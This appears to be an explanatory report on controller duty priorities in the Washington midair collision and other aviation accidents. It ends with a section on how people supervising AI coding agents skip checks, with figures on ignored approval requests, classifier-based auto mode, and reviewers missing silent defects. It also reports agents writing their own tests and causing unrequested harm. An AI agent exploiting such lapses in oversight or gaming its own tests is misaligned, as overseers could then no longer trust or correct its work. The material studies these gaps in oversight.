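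| 107 | He tells a departing jet to line up on runway 1 and wait | Separation and traffic flow |
| 100 | An Air Force helicopter asks for a route. He answers "stand by" | Request |
| 89 | He sends a jet that has just landed on to its taxiway | Clearing the runway |
| 71 | He clears the waiting jet for an immediate takeoff | Separation and traffic flow |
| 60 to 51 | He returns to the Air Force helicopter and approves its route | Request |
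| 33 | He approves a medical helicopter's route | Request |
| 26 | The conflict alert starts, with the airliner and the Army helicopter 1.6 miles apart | Alarm |
| 20 | He asks the Army helicopter whether it has the airliner in sight | Separation |
| 17 | He tells it to pass behind the airliner | Separation |
| 15 to 12 | The instructor pilot again reports an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation | Separation |
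| 4 | An arriving jet calls for the third time, and he starts to answer | Routine call |

The controller and the pilots on his channels made 29 transmissions in these two minutes, and none of his was to the airliner.

### The advisory he meant to give

The controller told investigators he had intended to go back and tell the airliner's crew about the helicopter. He had other priority duties on the runway, and he expected the airliner to land before the helicopter reached its path.

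This wasn't an additional service that he could drop for lack of time. When a pilot is keeping clear of a converging aircraft by sight, the message to the other crew is part of separation, so it had first priority. (The rules on visual separation are also where the government admitted a fault in the victims' lawsuit.)

The takeoff clearance arguably had first priority too, because the departing jet had to clear the runway crossing before the airliner arrived. The FAA's duty priority lists both tasks in the same clause without ranking them. But the route requests from the two other helicopters clearly ranked lower, and they took up most of the controller's radio time between 60 and 26 seconds before the collision. The medical helicopter was about 16 miles west of the airport. Either pilot could probably have waited a little longer.

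Unlike the advisory, those requests came from pilots who were waiting for an answer. The controller put off the Air Force helicopter's request and the advisory within a few seconds of each other. He told the helicopter to stand by and returned to it 34 seconds later, but he didn't return to the advisory. The medical helicopter's first call was cut off, so its pilot called again. The airliner's crew didn't know they were due an advisory, so they had no reason to call.

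The transcript also has a gap of about ten seconds, starting some 84 seconds before the collision, when nobody spoke on either channel. The advisory would have fitted into it. But the controller was probably watching the jet that had just landed, since he cleared the next one for takeoff soon afterwards. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority warns pilots that a controller may be busy even when the frequency is quiet.

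It's uncertain whether the advisory would have saved anyone. The airliner's collision avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact, and the crew still saw the helicopter only in the last second. Their workload was peaking as they turned onto the final approach at about 450 feet, and the helicopter's lights were indistinguishable from the city's until about ten seconds before the collision. A message a minute earlier would have reached them at a better time and told them where to look. The NTSB said only that the advisory "could have increased situation awareness".

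### The assistant's notes

The controller had an assistant, whose duties included watching the traffic around the airport and alerting him to conflicts. Because the positions were combined, she also had to monitor both frequencies. She told investigators that she had been writing down what the helicopters were doing. The NTSB concluded that in the last two minutes before the collision she should have been watching the aircraft in the air, and that the notes were a lower priority she could have finished when traffic eased.

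The NTSB's report gives two versions of when she was writing. In its account of her interview, she turned to her notes after hearing the controller tell the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, 17 seconds before the collision. In its analysis, she was already writing when the conflict alert sounded. If the first version is right, writing notes can't explain why she missed the conflict as it developed, though it would explain why she wasn't watching at the end.

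Either way, this is the failure that a clearer ranking of duties might have done most to prevent. Keeping notes on aircraft is a normal part of an assistant's job. The tower listed her main duties without ordering them, and the FAA's duty priority doesn't mention scanning. A minute without scanning also usually leaves no trace, unlike a gap in the notes. A tower could tell assistants in one sentence to stop writing whenever the local controller is handling more than a certain number of aircraft.

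### A question in place of an alert

When the controller saw the conflict, he asked the helicopter crew, "do you have that C-R-J in sight?" (A CRJ is a type of regional jet.) The NTSB judged that he should have issued safety alerts to both crews.

The NTSB explained his choice by the mental effort each option took. To issue the alert, he would have had to work out where the airliner was from the helicopter's point of view, estimate the distance, and choose an escape that didn't make things worse. People under heavy load and time pressure have less capacity for unusual situations. Asking whether a pilot still had traffic in sight required none of those steps, and he did it all the time.

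The question, the instruction to pass behind, the pilot's reply and the second approval took about nine seconds in all, while an alert in the FAA's standard wording takes perhaps six. Leaving out the alert therefore saved the controller mental effort rather than airtime.

The question was also a poor test of whether the crew had seen the right airplane. The helicopter's instructor pilot had probably picked out the wrong one two minutes earlier, when five sets of landing lights were lined up to the south. He believed he had the traffic in sight, so he said yes. If he had heard "ten o'clock", he would have looked left, where the airliner was, and might have discovered the mistake. Instead he seems to have concluded that the controller was worried about jets approaching runway 1, on his right. He told the pilot to come left, toward the airliner's path, and said, "I think that's why he's asking."

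The instruction to pass behind might have corrected him, but the crew never heard it because one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking. The crew had also missed the word "circling" in the first advisory because of poor reception. The controller gave the right information both times and had no way of knowing that the crew hadn't heard all of it.

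The FAA's rule was clear on this point and already gave the alert the highest priority. The NTSB found that with a standard alert either crew "could have taken immediate action to avert the impending collision". It didn't estimate how likely this was, and 20 seconds is little time for a controller to speak and a crew to understand and manoeuvre. But in its simulations of the accident, a newer collision avoidance system that could command a manoeuvre at that height cut the risk of collision by more than 90%. The existing system doesn't issue commands so close to the ground, so the airliner's crew depended on the controller to tell them to manoeuvre.

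### An alarm that sounded every few minutes

Without an alarm, even experienced controllers can be slow to notice trouble. In a study the NTSB cites, Crutchfield and colleagues (2021) found that experienced tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to notice abnormal events, depending on the event. Here the conflict alert gave 26 seconds of warning. A controller who took 14 seconds to notice the conflict unaided would have had a little time to spare, but one who took 204 seconds would have been far too late. Because the times varied so much between events, they can't be used to estimate how long this conflict should have taken to spot.

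The alarm went off often at Washington. Radar replays show five activations in the last 18 minutes before the collision. In the last half hour, its tone is audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions, though some of these caught the same alert still sounding. Controllers told investigators that the alarm often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths, or continued after they had dealt with the problem.

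The software uses three methods to detect a conflict. One looks for aircraft on straight converging paths, another for manoeuvring aircraft, and the third for aircraft that are simply close to each other. The alert has the same sound and flashing letters whichever method triggers it, so the controller has to work out how serious each alert is.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 alerts at 22 American facilities. Controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts at airport and approach facilities, and no operational errors resulted. When controllers did act, they usually did so before the alert began. The researchers estimated that 81% to 87% of alerts were a nuisance. The NTSB, which cites the study, warned that so many needless alerts may weaken responses to the few that matter.

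It is less clear how far desensitization explains the controller's behaviour. He didn't ignore the alarm. He responded about six seconds after it started, and part of that delay was spent finishing an exchange with the medical helicopter. Desensitization is easier to see in what he did next. The alert continued for about five seconds after he approved visual separation for the second time, and he turned to another jet. At a tower that relied on pilots to keep clear by sight, it was probably not unusual for an alarm to continue after a pilot had reported the traffic in sight. The supervisor, who was listening to the controller's transmissions on a loudspeaker, didn't remember the alert.

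The NTSB recommended that the FAA make alerts reflect the severity of the conflict. An FAA manager testified that available software improvements could add colours or different sounds for the three methods. This would make alerts easier to interpret, but it wouldn't reduce the number of needless alerts unless the FAA also changed what triggers them.

### Training, a risk tool and the ranking itself

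The NTSB called the FAA's guidance on good judgment "vague", but in its analysis it repeated the FAA's own reason for not writing a fuller list of priorities. It made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, and did not recommend changing paragraph 2-1-2, which sets out the order of duties.

The NTSB turned to training instead. It mainly recommended annual lessons in "threat and error management", a method that began in airline cockpits. Controllers learn to look for threats, such as congestion or poor radio reception, before these lead to errors, and to restore the margin of safety after an error has reduced it. An instructor would take them through realistic scenarios. The NTSB reasoned that case studies show how a real chain of events unfolds, and that practice makes good habits automatic, leaving more attention for the unexpected.

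The FAA had told the NTSB that it gave controllers such training in 2017, after a recommendation that followed two midair collisions in 2015. None of the controllers involved at Washington knew the term or the ideas behind it. The NTSB found no sign that the FAA had repeated the training, and had closed the recommendation in 2023 as "unacceptable action".

It is plausible that the training would help, but there is little evidence for it. The NTSB wrote that it "would have likely improved" the awareness of everyone in the tower, but it cited no trial in which trained controllers noticed conflicts sooner. The FAA's observations at two control centers found that about 15% of threats led to an error and 13% of errors to an unsafe state. Those figures describe how trouble develops but don't measure whether training reduces it. Training also has to work when the controller has the least attention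 to spare, though practising until the response is automatic is meant to address that.

The supervisor's tool has a better chance of making a difference, because supervisors would use it before controllers are overloaded. Washington's supervisors had a list of factors to consider when combining positions, such as weather, staffing and helicopter traffic, but no method for weighing them. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop a risk assessment tool for supervisors and to limit how long they may work without relief. It also asked that every tower log each decision to combine another position with local control, and the reason for it. On the night of the collision, darkness, steady helicopter traffic and the use of runway 33 were known well before the last two minutes. A supervisor who had to write down a reason for keeping the positions together would at least have had to consider these conditions.

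A separate NTSB recommendation comes closest to telling controllers what to do when they are busy. It calls for recurrent training on visual separation to cover how workload, traffic, weather and staffing should affect the decision to use it. This concerns how controllers separate aircraft rather than which duty they do first, but it could reduce the number of advisories they have to remember.

### The route and the reliance on sight

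The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the tower's errors after several other causes. It begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and its failure to review the route or act on warnings. It then lists the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear by sight. The tower team's degraded performance under the combined positions comes after these, and includes "misprioritization of duties", inadequate advisories and missing alerts.

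There is good evidence for putting the route first. After a near miss at the same place in 2013, a group of tower staff recommended moving or removing Route 4. According to Soper, the FAA did not act, and it also rejected a proposal to mark trouble spots on the helicopter chart. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded its altitude limits at some point. When the aircraft collided at 278 feet, the Black Hawk's altimeter was probably reading about 100 feet too low because of tolerances that the design allowed, so its crew would have believed they were below 200 feet.

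Visual separation had already failed before the controller left anything undone. He gave his first advisory almost two minutes before the collision, and it followed the rules. The instructor pilot reported the airliner in sight within seconds, although at that distance it was one point of light among several. The NTSB thought he had answered out of habit. Only 5% to 7% of the jets that landed from the south in the previous year had used runway 33, so he had little reason to expect one from his left.

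If the controller had applied standard separation instead, he would probably have had to hold the helicopter short of the approach path until the airliner landed. The NTSB acknowledged that doing this every time would mean frequent holds for helicopters and abandoned landings for airliners, which would add to controllers' work. Controllers used visual separation partly to cope with more traffic than the tower could comfortably handle. In 2023 the approach facility asked the FAA to lower the hourly arrival rate for runway 1 in good weather from 36 to 32, and a tower manager recalled district managers calling the request "too political". The FAA reduced the rate to 30 after the collision.

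But the route had existed since 1986, and pilots had kept clear of airliners by sight there for years. Those facts better explain why a collision was likely sooner or later than why it happened that night. The missing alert was the last chance for anyone on the ground to prevent it. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, wrote in a statement attached to the report that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". Her view is a sound guide to what should change first, since a redesigned route protects passengers even when the controller is overwhelmed, but it is less useful to a controller with twelve aircraft who has to decide which one to call next.

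In March 2025 the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts and barred the use of runway 33 during the limited helicopter operations that remain. Washington controllers no longer have to remember to warn an airliner landing on that runway about a helicopter on that part of the river.

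## What do other accidents show about duties done in the wrong order?

In the Washington collision, the safety alert that the controller never gave already ranked first in the FAA's order. Four other accidents help test whether a clearer ranking would have made a difference. In at least two of them, the controller didn't know there was a danger.

### A traffic count at Lexington

Shortly after 6 a.m. on 27 August 2006, Comair flight 5191, a regional jet, took off from the wrong runway at Blue Grass Airport in Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. The controller had cleared it to use runway 22, which was 7,003 feet long, but the crew used runway 26, which was half as long.

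The pilots chatted about other things while taxiing, according to the FAA's *Bombardier CL-600-2B19*, and the captain stopped at the line where aircraft wait to enter runway 26. They should have crossed the end of that runway and continued to runway 22. The first officer told the controller they were ready, and the controller answered three seconds later.

According to slides for the NTSB's board meeting (2007), the controller looked over runway 22, checked the radar display and found no other traffic before clearing the jet. He then finished handing off an earlier departure and turned to face a console to count flight progress strips, the slips that record each flight, for the hourly traffic count. He could see the waiting areas for both runways when he gave the clearance, Flight International reported, but he did not see the takeoff.

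It isn't obvious which duty the controller neglected. He had no other aircraft to separate from the jet, and the FAA's rule on safety alerts covers terrain, obstacles and other aircraft, not an aircraft lined up on the wrong runway. When reporters asked soon after the crash whether he should have watched the takeoff, FAA and NTSB officials were unclear or declined to answer, according to AVweb's *FAA Says KY Tower Was Understaffed*.

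The NTSB blamed the flight crew. Its members voted 3–2 that the controller was not to blame, according to Insurance Journal (2007), but the chairman, Mark Rosenker, stressed that controllers need to prioritise their time.

A traffic count ranks below every other duty in the FAA's order, however you read it, so the Lexington controller would have learned nothing new from a more detailed ranking. The NTSB instead recommended a ban on administrative tasks, which the FAA later narrowed to tasks that harm an operational duty. Under the narrower rule, the controller could still have argued that he was free to count strips, because he knew of no duty that he was neglecting.

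A ban would have left him free to look out of the window, but he would still have had to notice the mistake in time. A jet that accelerates steadily to about 130 knots covers 3,500 feet in roughly half a minute, so he would have had that long, plus the time the crew took to line up, to see the problem and call them. Comair's president, quoted by Kirby and Croft, argued that the accident might not have happened if the FAA had required the controller to give the airfield all his attention, and that degree of uncertainty seems right.

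The NTSB's other recommendation about controllers looks stronger. The NTSB asked the FAA to forbid takeoff clearances until an aircraft has crossed every runway on its way to the one it will use. The jet had not crossed runway 26, so under this rule the controller would have had to check where it was before he could clear it. The rule ties looking to the takeoff clearance, which a controller can't skip.

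Staffing may have mattered too. An FAA order required a second controller that morning, but the board could not decide whether one would have prevented the crash, according to Government Executive's *Crash probe raises issue of air traffic controller staffing* (2007).

### A light morning near Moncks Corner

On 7 July 2015, an F-16 fighter hit a small Cessna near Moncks Corner, South Carolina, killing both people in the Cessna. The F-16's pilot, who ejected, had been flying on instruments under the control of the Charleston approach facility. The Cessna had just left a small airport without a tower, and its pilot wasn't talking to any controller and wasn't required to.

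The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the collision gives the controller's account. She described the traffic as light and routine. She was working two combined radar positions, which was normal at Charleston, and a colleague was staffing the assistant's position. She had brought the F-16 down to 1,600 feet early, as she usually did to save time, and was then "pretty much done with him". When the Cessna appeared on her display, she assumed it would stay in the circuit around its airport, where aircraft typically flew below 1,000 feet.

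The Cessna kept climbing. The conflict alert sounded at 11:00:13, when the aircraft were 3.5 nautical miles and 400 feet apart. Three seconds later the controller told the F-16's pilot about traffic straight ahead at two miles. He said he was looking. At 11:00:26 she told him to turn left if he didn't have the traffic in sight. He asked her to confirm the distance, because he was looking at a radar target 20 miles away. At 11:00:33 she repeated the instruction and added "immediately". The aircraft collided 24 seconds later.

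The NTSB found that the probable cause was the controller's failure to resolve the conflict appropriately, and that the limits of see-and-avoid contributed. Air Combat Command's *F-16 Midair Collision Accident Investigation Released* (2016) reports that a separate Air Force board attributed the collision to both pilots' inability to see and avoid each other and to the controller's direction.

No lower-ranked task delayed the controller's response to the alarm, but she mistakenly began with an advisory, which suits a pilot who has time to search. This pilot had about 40 seconds, because the aircraft were closing at about 300 knots. She told him to turn if he could not see the Cessna, which gave him a reason to keep looking for it instead of turning. He then flew the turn on autopilot, at an ordinary rate, so that he could keep searching. She had expected a much harder turn, because she believed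 fighters "could turn on a dime".

The controller told the F-16 to turn left, across the Cessna's path, which the NTSB called the least conservative choice. She said she preferred it because it was quicker than turning north. The NTSB thought the flow of other arrivals had probably influenced her too, since a left turn kept the F-16 close to its approach. If so, keeping traffic moving, a secondary purpose of the system, helped shape an instruction meant to prevent a collision. The FAA's duty priority ranks one task against another, so it doesn't cover a compromise within a single instruction.

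The controller also had a better chance to act in the two and a half minutes that the Cessna was on the display before the alarm. A traffic advisory then would have been an additional service, and her workload would have permitted it. She gave it late because she had assumed the Cessna would stay low, and ranking advisories higher would not have corrected that assumption.

### Nine aircraft at Brown Field

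The collision at Brown Field, a municipal airport in San Diego, came closer to a case of duties done in the wrong order. On 16 August 2015, a Sabreliner jet hit a Cessna in the circuit, killing all five people aboard the two aircraft.

A private company ran the tower under contract to the FAA. That morning one controller covered local and ground control together while training a colleague. When traffic built up, he took over the radio. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on this collision compares his load of nine aircraft with his own stated limit of four on one runway and three on the other. In the next two minutes he failed to answer one pilot's request to leave the area, named the wrong runway in a takeoff clearance and gave a helicopter the wrong turn. He corrected the last two within seconds. The jet's cockpit recorder picked up its pilot saying, "he's like panicking."

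| Time | What the controller did |
|---|---|
| 11:02:32 | Told a Cessna to fly a full circle, to keep it clear of the jet. He had confused it with another Cessna, which was the one beside the jet |
| 11:02:42 | Told the jet to turn toward the runway, across the path of the Cessna beside it |
| 11:02:56 | Saw that this Cessna wasn't circling, and called the one he had spoken to before |
| 11:03:04 | Called the correct Cessna, then asked whether it was still flying alongside the runway |

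The collision followed within seconds. The pilot of the first Cessna, more than two miles away, had acknowledged the instruction and begun to circle. The controller took that reply to mean the conflict was over and turned the jet without looking up to check.

According to the NTSB, the controller should have sent the jet a safety alert as soon as he saw that the nearby Cessna wasn't turning. He was uncertain only about which Cessna it was, and he could have told the jet to climb without knowing. Instead he used his last calls to try to identify the Cessna. He agreed afterwards that he should have issued an alert, but said that by the time he realised the jet was turning into the Cessna, it was too late.

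The FAA's order already put the alert first. Teaching the controller a more specific habit might have helped, such as warning the aircraft he was sure of before trying to identify the other. Instead, ten days later, the tower made its controllers reread the paragraphs on safety alerts and traffic advisories before they next worked a position.

Reducing the load earlier would probably have done more. The controller could have sent traffic away or given ground control to the trainee, who was qualified for it. He was also the controller-in-charge, so the decision was his, but he did neither. Four years earlier, in *Safety Recommendation* (2011), the NTSB had asked the FAA to stop controllers from supervising while they worked traffic. It had found that in many such events enough people were on duty to separate the two jobs. At Brown Field, three controllers were in the facility. Because the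 controller was his own supervisor, he had to recognise that he was overloaded and act on it himself.

### What became of recommendation A-16-51

The NTSB responded to both collisions in *Educating Controllers on Two Midair Collisions* (2016). It quoted the FAA's paragraph on duty priority, called the order's guidance "general", and proposed examples instead of a longer list. In Recommendation A-16-51, it asked the FAA and three companies that run contract towers to use the two accidents as case studies in controllers' initial and recurrent training.

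| Recipient | What it did | How the NTSB closed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Serco | Required all its controllers to see the NTSB's presentations on the accidents | Acceptable, 2018 |
| Midwest Air Traffic Control | Briefed new controllers in person and added the cases to annual training | Acceptable, 2018 |
| Robinson Aviation | Built yearly refresher training on the two cases, including the priority of duties | Acceptable, 2019 |
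| FAA | Gave general training on threats, errors and emergencies, without the two cases | Unacceptable, 2023 |

The FAA's part took more than five years. When the NTSB asked for details in March 2018, FAA staff said they couldn't share any. The FAA sent one course in 2020 and the other in 2022. It wrote that it saw "a greater benefit in reinforcing best practices" and did not intend to include the accidents. The NTSB found neither those accidents nor similar ones in the course material.

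The FAA's preference is defensible in principle, since controllers can learn from work that goes well. But people have argued for both methods without measuring their results. Three companies used the case studies and the FAA did not, which could have served as a rough experiment, but nobody seems to have compared how their controllers later handled conflicts. Any comparison would have to allow for differences in traffic between contract towers and the FAA's own.

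### Two clearances for one runway at LaGuardia

On the night of 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway. Both pilots died and 39 other people were injured. The NTSB has published only preliminary findings, which may change.

The controller cleared the jet to land on runway 4 at 11:35:07 p.m., according to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*. At 11:37:04, when the jet was a quarter of a mile out and 130 feet up, he cleared the truck and the vehicles behind it to cross the same runway. He told the truck to stop eight seconds later and again eight seconds after that, but it kept accelerating. *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision* (Funk, 2026) reports that one of the two firefighters aboard heard "stop, stop, stop" but didn't know whom the controller meant. The truck was already on the runway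 when he heard "Truck 1".

Two controllers were in the tower, as scheduled for the midnight shift. One was both ground controller and controller-in-charge, and was dealing with an airliner that had abandoned two takeoffs and then declared an emergency. The convoy was on its way to that airliner. The local controller was transmitting on both the local and ground frequencies.

Separating a landing aircraft from a vehicle on its runway is first-priority work, and any ranking of duties would have put the jet ahead of the truck's crossing, which could wait. The preliminary findings don't explain why the controller cleared the truck to cross. He may have lost track of the jet in the two minutes after clearing it to land, in which case he never faced a choice between duties. Once he saw the conflict, he did the right thing first, but his words may not have identified the truck quickly enough.

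The tower's surface radar should have been a backup, but it gave no alert. None of the emergency vehicles had a transponder, and the system couldn't tell the vehicles in the group apart. A transponder on the truck might have given the controller a warning that didn't depend on his memory.

Because of delays, more than twice as many flights as scheduled were operating after 10 p.m., while the tower had its usual two people for the midnight shift. WYSU's *An air traffic controller was juggling extra roles* (2026) reported that LaGuardia had 33 controllers against a target of 37, so the airport was not especially short of staff overall. A rule that kept evening controllers on whenever late traffic passed a set level would have matched the staffing to the night's work. Once the emergency began, someone other than the controller-in-charge would have had to apply the rule, because he was working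 a position himself.

Homendy, the NTSB's chair, cautioned in March against "pointing fingers at controllers" and said the tower's workload was heavy. In August the FAA moved to fire two controllers. *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (Larson, Robbins and Rose, 2026) reported that the move had opened a wider debate about staffing, safety and the "early shove", controllers' slang for leaving before a shift ends. Dismissals may deter individual lapses, but they would not equip a fire truck with a transponder or add a third controller to the tower. If colleagues turn out to have gone home early, the remedy would be to enforce the staffing plan, and the ranking of duties would still be irrelevant.

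### The shifts that nobody investigates

Investigators study these cases because people died. They have no reason to investigate an afternoon when a controller skipped six advisories and kept two airliners apart. The NTSB wrote that controllers perform very effectively "a vast majority of the time", but gave no figure. Accident files therefore can't establish whether dropping a service is dangerous, or how often it is the right decision.

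An invented example shows how much the missing cases matter. Suppose investigators find that a controller left out a traffic advisory before 60% of midair collisions. What this means depends on how often controllers leave out advisories in all close encounters, including the harmless ones:

| Share of all close encounters without an advisory | Risk without an advisory, compared with the risk when one is given |
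|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 times as high |
| 60% | The same |
| 80% | About 0.4 times as high |

In the first row, encounters without an advisory make up 30% of encounters and 60% of collisions, a ratio of 2. Encounters with one make up the other 70% of encounters and 40% of collisions, a ratio of about 0.57. The collision rate is therefore about 3.5 times as high without an advisory as with one. The same accident file is consistent with all three rows.

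The FAA's reporting programmes don't fill the gap, because controllers and pilots mostly file a report when they think something has gone wrong. Recorded aircraft positions are more useful because they also cover flights where nothing went wrong. Researchers could use them to find every pair of aircraft that passed within, say, 1.5 miles and 500 feet of each other, then check the radio recordings for whether the controller gave an advisory, how early, and how busy the frequency was. Collisions are too rare to serve as the outcome, so the study would have to count something more common, such as commands from collision avoidance systems.

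If such commands occurred in 1% of encounters with an advisory and 2% of those without, a manageable sample of about 2,300 encounters of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would have to compare encounters at similar levels of traffic, because controllers drop more advisories when they are busy and busy periods may be riskier anyway. They would also have to match encounters by geometry, because controllers presumably drop the advisories that look least necessary, which would make omissions appear safer than they are. A simulator study with randomly assigned advisories would avoid this problem, though controllers may behave differently when no real aircraft are at risk.

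The recordings could also show how often a controller who kept up every advisory on a crowded frequency was late with a turn that two airliners needed. Accident files rarely include such delays.

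## Which checks on AI agents are skipped when reviewers run out of time?

In the 2026 evidence, nearly all of it from programming, people who supervise AI agents tend to first stop watching the agent work and then stop reading each of its permission requests. They keep reading its plan before the work starts and the test results at the end.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. A programmer might ask one to add refunds to a billing program. The agent reads the program's files, writes new code, runs commands on the programmer's computer, and tries again if something fails. It can do harm at any of these steps, for example by deleting a file that has no backup or by leaving the refund out of the total.

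### Where a person can check the work

Before an agent starts work, a person can limit what it may do and read its plan. During the work, the person can watch, or answer the agent's requests for approval. The agent pauses at each request until someone allows the action. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) treats these pauses as a basic component of software built around agents. Afterwards, the person can run automatic tests, read the code, or spot-check parts of it. Companies also keep a full transcript of each session, which another AI system usually reads first.

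Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they use these checks. Many put effort in early by writing standing instructions, listing things the agent must never delete, and revising the plan with the agent before letting it start. They rarely watched it run. They talked most about reviewing the finished work.

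The developers had some reason not to watch. They had broken their work into small pieces that agents finished quickly, so they could wait for the result. Short runs seem to have been common elsewhere too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% of 86 deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

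The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents now run for much longer. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m., and the engineer found three proposed code changes in the morning. Nobody is likely to watch an agent for seven hours overnight.

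### How the work outgrows the reviewer

If each agent asks for approval 20 times an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to read carefully, one agent uses 10 minutes of the reviewer's hour. Six agents use the whole hour, which leaves no time to review the plans or the code. If the reviewer starts a seventh agent, some requests have to wait or go unread.

The reviewer can safely leave an agent waiting for permission because it does nothing in the meantime, whereas an aircraft keeps flying while the air traffic controller is busy. Reviewers are under pressure to approve requests unread mainly because waiting delays the agent's work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, that its agents spend about 80% of their sessions waiting for a person.

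Removing the requests still leaves the reviewer with the output, which also grows. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a fleet of agents can produce more code changes without adding any capacity to review them. Another engineer in Anthropic's article has started 2,425 sessions since December, at least six a day including weekends. He could skim the results of that many sessions, but he would struggle to read every line.

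Reading code also takes longer when someone else wrote it. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real coding sessions and found that in 41% of cases, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that the user kept. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood agent-written code only superficially, and one spent a long time finding out how to change a font size. Corrections add to the reviewing, because an agent asked to fix one fault may alter something else, and the developer has to review the whole change again.

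### The shortcuts developers take

The developers in the interviews relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's explanation or its summary of changes, and expected to notice anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know.

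The first two replace a long check with a shorter one. They work if the agent follows its plan and the tests cover what matters, but the agent often writes the tests as well. When it does, developers depend on it for both the work and the evidence that the work is good. Skimming works for errors that are easy to see, such as an unnecessary function.

The fourth shortcut is the most worrying, because it removes scrutiny where the developer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and the lines "looked legit", but a beginner can judge little beyond whether code looks plausible.

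Developers also reviewed code more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent run freely when he only needed a demonstration. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts a necessary adaptation to work that is too fast and too large to review completely. That seems fair, but interviews about habits can't measure how many faults get through as a result.

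### Approving without reading

The best figures on approval requests come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code used to ask users before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier checks each action, and only the actions it blocks may come back to the user.

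Users had been approving 97% of the requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, which suggests they read plans more closely, although people also reject plans because they want the work done differently.

Many users had already dropped the check themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests switched off. A controller who drops advisories when the sector is busy can resume them when traffic eases, but a standing rule skips the check however busy the user is.

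Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, a research vendor replaced an approval request with a clearly dangerous command.

| Who or what examined the command | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Testers, early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more requests | About 5% |
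| Auto mode's classifier | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If each tester had read every request as a backup to the classifier, the number of commands stopped would have risen from 937 to 943.

The testers had no project of their own to lose, so developers working on a live system might be more careful. The testers also saw every request, and a person who saw only a few doubtful ones might do better. Anthropic sells the product it was testing and benefits when agents run for longer. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it also found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model did the grading, and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work. Even allowing for all this, a catch rate of one in seven for obviously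 dangerous commands is very low, and reading approval requests is the check with the weakest evidence in its favour.

### Confident reviewers who missed the defect

Wang and colleagues cite *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 people who were confident while missing faults in an agent's code. Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

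Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking them whether they were sure would have been a poor check, much like asking the helicopter crew over the Potomac whether they had the airliner in sight.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond running the supplied tests. In 23 cases, however, the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance wouldn't have been zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In five cases participants got a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it.

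Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time on the repair, so the gap doesn't measure how much longer they looked. But working out what could be wrong takes thought, and reviewers can easily cut that short while still running every routine test. A company that counts completed reviews wouldn't notice that this had happened.

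A visible failure made participants more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. Participants also fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half of the study, after seeing their results from the first half, when they fixed 28%. One said he had begun to suspect traps, which a reviewer at work has less reason to do.

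The tasks were short and somewhat artificial. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so a different set of defects would have produced a different average.

### How much does a person need to read?

Reviewers who can't read everything need to choose which cases to send to a person. Wang and colleagues also cite *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study that compared two agents with nearly equal accuracy. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%.

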